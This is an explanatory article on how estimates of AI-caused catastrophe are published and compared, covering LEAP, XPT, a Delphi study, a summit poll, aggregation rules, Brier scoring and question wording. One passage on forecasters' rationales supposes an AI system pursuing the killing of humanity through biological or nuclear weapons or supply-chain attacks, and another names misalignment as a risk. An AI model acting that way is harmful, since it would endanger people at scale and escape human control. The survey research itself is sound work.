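# How probability estimates of AI-caused catastrophe are published and revised

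## What does a published probability of AI catastrophe say?

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe come from research institutes, survey teams and, since September 2026, a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. Each estimate attaches a percentage to an event and usually to a date, such as a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compute the percentage from past cases as an insurer does for car accidents. Most estimates come from asking AI specialists, or forecasters with a good record on other subjects, and combining their answers, for example by taking the mean or median. AI researchers and journalists often call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

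Two recent estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2030 differ by a factor of about seventy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from AI's "dangerous capabilities" by 2030 at 21.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel on AI called LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), also asked about catastrophe by 2030. Its median AI expert answered 0.3%, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr, relaying *Bloomberg*.

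The panels were answering different questions, because the Delphi study and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) use different definitions.

| | Saeri and colleagues: 21.5% | Forecasting Research Institute: 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years |
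| Cause | "Dangerous capabilities", one of 24 AI risks, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | AI as the direct cause |
| Period | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mid-2026 to 2030 |
| Condition | No additional AI-specific safeguards ("business as usual") | None |
| Opinion | Mean of experts rating risks in their own field | Median AI expert |

### What a comparison needs

The harm threshold probably accounts for most of the gap. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's top severity level begins at one million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so an event can reach it without killing anybody. That loss is roughly five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, which sets out the scale, puts losses from $100 billion to beyond $10 trillion on the same level, along with authoritarian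 lock-in and an existential threat to humanity. Saeri and colleagues concede that these anchors may not be equivalent, since authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The same effect appears within a single panel. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 2%. Experts also gave a 25% chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031, which is most naturally read as conditional on its happening by 2050. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about 15% by 2031, not far from the Delphi study's 21.5% for a loosely similar event. The product of two medians is only a rough estimate, and the events still differ, but most of the seventyfold gap is gone.

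The word "catastrophic" doesn't by itself specify which event someone means. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use it for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population and allows eventual recovery. They use "existential" for threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction. An event that sounds worse can also be given a higher probability. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* lists 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, beside LEAP's 5% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. These figures don't contradict each other, because disempowerment need not kill anyone and different people gave the two estimates.

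The probability also depends on what counts as AI causing the harm. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about this in their written reasons. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the routes without AI as large risks in their own right. One participant quoted by Insider.gr expected the most plausible routes to run through human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Two forecasters could agree on how likely a nuclear war is to begin after an AI system misreads a radar signal, yet report different probabilities of AI-caused catastrophe if only one of them counts that war as caused by AI.

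Defining a disaster by a monetary threshold raises an odder version of the problem. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* is a post comparing questions on two forecasting sites. In the discussion of the post, a reader noted that the sudden fame of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had a roughly $1 trillion effect on the technology sector, and asked whether that counted. The reply was that most of the questions explicitly excluded it, but two did not.

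A percentage without a deadline means very little, because any steady risk, however small, approaches certainty over a long enough period. Grey and Segerie observe that many experts who give a p(doom) specify no time frame. The event is often defined just as loosely. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A list that ranks well-known researchers by p(doom) therefore combines answers to different questions. LEAP's question has a second time limit, a five-year window for the deaths, so a decline that killed the same number of people over thirty years could fall outside the definition.

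Many published figures are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that hold only under a stated assumption. The 21.5% is conditional on business as usual. Assuming "pragmatic mitigations" instead, the Delphi experts put the same risk at 12%. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of those mitigations short to avoid anchoring people on numbers, but they acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

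Who is asked can matter as much as anything in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The median of a mixed panel would depend heavily on how many of each the organisers had invited. In LEAP, the groups differed less, and not always in the same direction. Its superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, gave a lower probability than the AI experts for a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 (0.88% against 2%) but a higher one for the smaller harm event (70% against 62%). The general public gave 35% for the smaller event.

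Readers should also check that a published percentage is a probability of the event. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a figure that could be mistaken for the chance of rapid AI progress. The survey item asked what share of LEAP's own panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

### Three meanings of "range"

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, publishes estimates for possible precursors of existential catastrophe. For unintentional biological or chemical disasters, Samotsvety (2024) gives a "range" of 0.8% to 10%. These are the lowest and highest of three individual answers (0.8%, 2% and 10%), which the group combined into 2.6%. This kind of range measures how much the forecasters disagree, and each of them might be quite sure of their own answer.

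A single person can also give a range. Axios reports an estimate of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A range is slightly odd for an event that either happens or doesn't, since a bet needs only one probability. It presumably indicates how far the person would expect their estimate to move with more evidence or thought. Ranges are easier to interpret for quantities. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave a median of $70 billion for the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031, and a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

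A gap between scenarios need not reflect doubt or disagreement, because the same forecaster can give each scenario a different probability. LEAP's median expert put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow, with AI only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, while Insider.gr reports that the odds roughly double under rapid progress. Both descriptions are fair, because the institute compares rapid progress with slow progress and Insider.gr's figure compares it with the forecast that assumes no scenario.

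The 5% includes the effects of other conditions that may accompany rapid progress by 2030, such as governments failing to cooperate or companies cutting corners, so the rise from 1% to 5% does not isolate the harm caused by speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw in conditional forecasting, where people ask a conditional question when they want a causal answer. The institute claims only to "partially identify" the additional risk.

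Saeri and colleagues report a panel mean of 21.5%, with a bootstrapped 95% confidence interval of [16.9, 26.4]. To compute such an interval, a statistician repeatedly redraws a panel at random from the answers actually given and records how much the mean moves. The interval shows how far the mean might have shifted with another sample of similar experts. It would narrow with more participants, even if they disagreed just as much, and it doesn't measure whether such experts are right.

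### Belief, frequency and scoring

A probability can be a long-run frequency or a degree of belief. As a frequency, a 10% chance of rain means that about one in ten days with that forecast turn out wet. A degree of belief measures how strongly a person expects an event, so someone who gives an event a 2% probability should consider odds of 49 to 1 against it fair. The figures for AI catastrophe are all degrees of belief, because a year such as 2050 happens only once and there is no long run in which to count catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

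*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* distinguishes three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past observations of similar cases, deduction from a model of the world that both sides trust, and subjective estimation. Car insurers rely on past observations. Estimates of asteroid impact combine observation with physics. The essay argues that there is neither a set of similar cases nor an adequate theory for human extinction through AI. It grants that the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree, since even an insurer has to choose which drivers count as similar.

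A forecaster's degrees of belief are well calibrated if they match how often the events happen. If a forecaster has given 10% to hundreds of separate events, anyone can count whether about a tenth of them happened. Someone first has to resolve each question by deciding whether the event occurred, and the answer can depend on small details of wording. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

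Once a question has resolved, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% for a government restriction and another gives 95%. If the restriction comes, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.0025. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.9025, so the bolder forecaster loses much more by being wrong than they gain by being right. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

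The Brier score barely distinguishes between low-probability forecasts of very rare events. If 2030 ends without an AI-caused catastrophe, LEAP's median expert forecast (0.3%) will score 0.000009 and its median superforecaster forecast (0.1%) 0.000001. Although the first forecast is three times the second, the outcome will provide almost no evidence about which was better.

Forecasts of extinction are difficult to score even in principle. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. If it comes true, nobody is left to resolve the question, so people can score a forecast of extinction only in worlds where extinction did not happen.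 In all of those worlds o is 0 and the score reduces to p², so a forecast of 0% scores best, however large the risk really was. Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity avoid this problem because survivors could score them.

### From a cumulative probability to a yearly rate

LEAP's median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It is hard to see from these whether the expert thinks the danger is growing, because a longer period gives any event more chances to happen. The hazard rate removes the effect of length: it is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of getting through t years without the event is e^(−ht). That must equal 1 − P, where P is the cumulative probability, and so

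h = −ln(1 − P) / t

When P is small, this rate is about P divided by t. For a period that begins later, one first divides the chance of reaching its end without a catastrophe by the chance of reaching its start without one. From the end of 2030 to the end of 2050, the rate is −ln(0.98 / 0.997) / 20, or about 0.09% a year. The table gives the rates for LEAP's medians, counting four and a half years from the survey in mid-2026 to the end of 2030.

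| Median forecast | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1%, 0.88%, 2.4% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The experts' probability rises from 0.3% to 5% almost entirely because the later figure covers more years. Their yearly risk barely changes, rising slightly before the middle of the century and then falling. Under rapid progress, the yearly risk is high from the start, at about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards, whereas in the other three rows it rises after 2030 before it falls. The constant rate within each period is assumed for convenience, and nobody on the panel claimed that the risk in 2027 equals the risk in 2030.

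These rates are only indicative, because each row combines medians from separate questions. The median expert for 2030 may not be the median expert for 2050, so the three numbers may not match any one person's view. The rates are also sensitive to small changes in the medians. If the experts' median for 2050 had been 3% instead of 2%, the yearly rate would have been 0.14% for 2031–2050 and 0.04% after 2050, producing a pronounced mid-century peak instead of a nearly flat line.

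## Who publishes such estimates, and what are their current figures?

Most of the figures in circulation come from a handful of surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two, a tournament in 2022 and the LEAP panel, and asked about the death of a tenth of humanity in both. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the Delphi study. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled the AI safety leaders who attended. The 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment that Globaia lists comes from AI Impacts, which surveys authors at the leading AI conferences.

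### Two panels on the death of a tenth of humanity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are no longer current. In a summary co-written with the institute, Hadshar counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, although the tables in the same summary list 88 superforecasters. The experts worked on several global dangers, and only about 30 specialised in AI. The tournament's "AI expert" medians come from that smaller group.

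Over four stages, participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote up the arguments on both sides. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written reasoning. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Under this method, participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and the most accurate predictions score highest. This gives people a reason to make an effort now, but it directly measures their knowledge of other people's opinions.

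The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Dividing each group's median extinction figure by its median catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. The result is about one in four for the experts and one in six for the superforecasters. For nuclear war, the superforecasters gave 4% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 0.074% for extinction, a ratio of about one in fifty. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

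The institute's current figures come from LEAP, a series of surveys, called waves, that put new questions to the same panel every few weeks. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used almost the same definition of a catastrophe as XPT. The experts' median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for the same dates were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

LEAP uses the word "expert" more broadly than XPT did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Economists and think-tank researchers made up more than half of the experts, so LEAP's median expert could easily be someone who studies labour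 markets or regulation and has never trained a model.

A median also doesn't show how uncertain each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analyzed forecasts from LEAP's early waves, which mostly concerned AI progress. They found that about half of the total variation came from uncertainty within individual experts and the other half from disagreement between them. Roughly half would therefore have remained even if the experts had all come to hold the same view.

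Harford reports that the AI models forecasting for the new dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These upper limits are consistent with the median forecasts of LEAP's human experts.

### Smaller and broader harms

The medians for Wave 9's smaller event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, were far higher, at 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035.

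According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Many of these would be industrial accidents in which an AI system played some part, so a forecaster can expect one by 2050 without believing that AI could ever threaten humanity as a whole.

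The Delphi study's threshold is harder to compare with LEAP's two events. Its death toll lies between theirs, its financial loss is about the same as in the smaller event, and its intangible harms have no counterpart in LEAP. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm that the experts considered, including physical injury, privacy, democratic norms and toxic content.

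The panel of 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). It included university researchers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees sat on the panel. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how the data were collected or analyzed.

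The study ran for three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, so each percentage is based on fewer than 272 people. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech publishes the average number of points given to the top level as the chance of catastrophe.

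Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of 10% or more by 2030. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest, at 21.5%, which Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) rounded to a one-in-five chance. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, the centralisation of power at 18.0%, competitive dynamics between developers or states at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%. Misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, was at about 17%. Saeri and colleagues report that "pragmatic mitigations" lowered that estimate by 8 points, to 9%.

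It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one alarming number. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading, because nobody on the panel estimated the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. One AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The percentages are consistent with anything from 21.5% to near certainty, so they don't give an overall probability of AI catastrophe by 2030.

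### People who already work on the danger

The highest recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading people in AI safety and existential risk. Attendees surveyed in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

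The respondents were selected in several ways. They had made careers of reducing existential risk, which few people do if they consider the risk negligible. The organisers had invited them, they had chosen to attend and answer, and 59 had agreed to share their responses publicly. One researcher objected that the guest list favoured people with a particular outlook, associated with the effective altruism movement and a few research offices. The organisers accepted this as a fair description of an event about existential risk, but denied that it made the attendees uniform.

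The question also doesn't specify a cause, so a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI would count. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted only a future in which almost none of humanity's values survive. The 25% is therefore best read as this community's estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future, from any cause.

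People who work on other kinds of danger can give quite different estimates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of national security specialists that defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. Of the respondents, 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe. The median estimate was therefore below 5%, even though the threshold was one-eightieth of the deaths in LEAP's definition.

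### The figures side by side

| Study | When people answered | Respondents | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 12% by 2100 (medians) |
| XPT | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Same | 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% |
| XPT | June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050, 3% by 2100 (medians) |
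| XPT | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Same | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% |
| LEAP, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Experts (277 in Wave 2) | AI directly causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 (medians) |
| LEAP, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Superforecasters (58 in Wave 2) | Same | 0.1%, 0.88%, 2.4% |
| LEAP, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Experts, superforecasters, public | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050: 62%, 70%, 35% (medians) |
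| Delphi study | Late 2025 | Specialists in each risk, from a panel of 272 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm, without added safeguards | By 2030: at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, 21.5% for the highest (means) |
| Summit survey | February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100: 25% (median), 34% (mean) |
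| AIRO | September 2026 | AI models | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | Below 0.5% by 2030, below 5% by 2050 |

The estimates in this table can differ because of definitions, when people answered different questions, or because of selection, when different sorts of people answered. Differences that remain when one panel answers one question are real disagreement. Selection matters only because people disagree. If every AI specialist gave 2%, the choice of specialists would not affect the result.

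### What definitions explain

The same people give different estimates depending on how catastrophe is defined. XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then, a fourfold difference. The superforecasters' estimates for the two outcomes differed by a factor of nearly six for the period to 2100 and a hundred for the period to 2030.

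Saeri and colleagues also point to the definition when they compare their results with those of earlier tournaments, which had put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. They add that their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This reasonably supports the Delphi figures as estimates of the probability of a large or very expensive accident, though an order of magnitude is a wide margin for a figure of 21.5%.

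Part of the difference also arises because the Delphi study uses the mean of its experts' answers, while XPT and LEAP use the median. A few very high answers can raise the mean while barely changing the median. This happened in the summit survey, where the 59 answers had a mean of 34% and a median of 25%.

Selection probably explains more of the gap between the summit's 25% and the 5% from LEAP's experts than definitions do, because the summit's guest list was filtered. The summit's event is broader in that it includes disempowerment without deaths and causes other than AI, but narrower in that it excludes a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and allows recovery. Nobody has put the summit's question to LEAP's panel, so how much the wording matters is unknown.

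### What selection explains

XPT and LEAP asked nearly the same question of differently chosen experts. The median estimate for 2100 was 12% among XPT's AI experts in 2022 and 5% among LEAP's experts in 2026. The superforecasters' median barely changed, going from 2.13% to 2.4%. If events since 2022 had shown the danger to be smaller, their estimate would probably have fallen too. The difference in how the experts were chosen therefore seems a better explanation for their lower median, although experts and superforecasters might have reacted differently to the same news.

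The known facts about XPT's experts suggest the same thing. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote a passage from the full paper that puts the share of experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup at about 42%, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%).

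One reader suggested that the experts who chose to take part were not typical of their fields. A superforecaster already forecasts as a hobby, but a professor who agrees to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. This is plausible but untested. To test it, the reader proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on unrelated subjects.

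Selection can also make the low figures look more reliable than they are. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If those discussions have made their views more alike, two surveys with medians of 2.13% and 2.4% provide less independent confirmation than they appear to.

XPT's expert median was sensitive to who was included because there were only 30 AI experts. The top fifth of them by reciprocal score, five people, had a median of 3% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, a quarter of the whole group's median.

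In the Delphi study, only specialists in each risk rated its severity, so the ratings may reflect who chooses to specialise in a risk as well as what they know about it. Someone who has spent years on AI-enabled cyberattacks may know the danger better than anyone else, or may have chosen the field because they already found it alarming, and the study can't separate these explanations. The whole panel also named the three of the 24 risks that worried them most, and no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. Unhealthy overreliance on AI ranked eighth on these lists but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings, so specialists do not always take the gloomier view of their own subject.

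### What remains as disagreement

Some estimates differ even when they answer the same question. In XPT, experts and superforecasters answered identical questions in the same months. Their answers on extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even excluding the seven people who answered zero. The 20% and 0.12% from the institute's adversarial collaboration were also answers to a single question. The institute recruited those participants because they disagreed, so the project shows how far apart informed people can be but not how many hold each view.

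The two sides may disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. A follow-up survey after XPT allows a rough test of this. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
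| Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Both groups raised their estimates, and the ratio between them fell from about nine to six, so agreement about timing would have removed only a small part of the disagreement. The test is crude, since only 23 experts answered the conditional question and the follow-up left "extinction" undefined. The summit survey suggests something similar about a much more worried group. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

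Most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once such systems exist. In the team rationales that Hadshar collected, sceptics argued that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard for an AI system, because millions of people live in remote places, the system would gain little from hunting them down, and the victims would defend themselves. Those who gave higher figures answered that there are many possible methods, including biological and nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that only one attempt has to succeed.

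The teams also disagreed about whether people would give AI systems the necessary power. Sceptics expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems because of the obvious danger. Others expected them to hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient. The question is partly economic and political, so expertise in machine learning may be of limited help.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that months of discussion changed few participants' minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback on a forecast could take over a week, by which time the details were hard to remember, and that most teammates were anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions in depth, and doubted that comment threads were adequate for such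 complicated subjects.

Better conversations might have helped, but the forecasters most and least worried about AI already largely agreed about the next few years. They gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the same discussion. They drew opposite conclusions about the rest of the century, so if the next few years go as both groups expect, neither will have much reason to change its mind.

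## How much does the way of asking change the number?

Survey designers choose the wording, the answer scale, the respondents and the rule for combining answers. Any of these choices can change the published figure as much as important news about AI would. For example, reporting the mean of the same answers instead of the median can raise an estimate about fivefold, which is also about how much higher LEAP's forecasts for 2050 were under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

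### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 23.2% and the median is 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

o = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

Converting back to a probability, o/(1 + o), gives about 6.1%. The table shows how much each result depends on a single expert.

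| Rule | Answers as given | Highest answer 50% instead of 90% | Lowest answer 1 in 100 billion instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.2% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 4.0% | 0.16% |

Someone who thinks one of the five experts is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean, because each view has a one-in-five chance of being right and the overall probability is the average. The drawback is that one person can dominate, since the 90% answer contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points. That is reasonable if the fifth expert may know something the others don't, but not if the fifth expert misread the question.

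The median describes a typical panel member's belief well, because careless or exaggerated answers hardly affect it. But it leaves out how worried the most worried members are, a serious omission for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. The two highest answers could both rise to 99% and the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean of odds depends on the ratios between odds, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as the step from 1% to 10%. This makes sense if experts on rare events tend to be wrong by a factor of ten rather than by ten percentage points. The method also handles shared evidence consistently. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, and the result rises from 6.1% to 11.6%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 23.2% to 28.0%, so its odds increase by less than a third.

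This rule is sensitive to very small answers, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT data, excludes answers of exactly zero as nonsensical. The lowest remaining answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 in 100 billion, the figure used in the table. For all participants together, the analysis gives a geometric mean equivalent to about 0.4% by 2100, close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and far below the AI experts' 3%.

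All three rules give every participant the same weight. XPT participants also predicted one another's answers, so an analyst could instead give more weight to those who did this well, which might change the estimate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%.

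The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate may predict the group's estimates badly whether or not their own is right. Weighting by this skill could then penalise people for disagreeing with the majority.

### Small changes of wording

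AI Impacts tried several versions of its extinction question on the 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Other respondents, whose version named humans' inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, gave a median of 10%.

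The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Naming a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine. The doubling may exaggerate the shift in opinion, because people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a small shift can move the median from one to the other. Still, a reader who saw the two figures in separate articles could easily think researchers had changed their minds.

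Questions about dates show the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, asked for the same forecasts in two ways. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others asked for the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both formats give points on the same curve, yet the answers differed for every event. The researchers averaged the two, which gives a usable curve but doesn't show which format came closer to what people believed.

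*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that framing shifts estimates of when advanced AI will arrive by 10 to 15 years when the estimates share one definition of it. Such a shift matters for any risk estimate with a deadline. For a forecaster who expects a constant yearly risk of catastrophe once advanced AI exists, arrival in 2035 means 15 years of risk before 2050, while arrival in 2047 means three. The probability of catastrophe by 2050 is therefore about five times as high with the earlier date.

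A much larger gap in the 2023 survey is harder to interpret. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some critics attribute this 69-year gap to wording. But Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the two events.

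### Two per cent or 1 in 30 million

By far the largest effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the test to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute recruited 912 college graduates through the online platform Prolific and asked them for percentages. Their median estimates fell between those of XPT's superforecasters and experts.

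The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again and gave them about ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, participants had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Percentage question | "1 in X" question with examples | Ratio |
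|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

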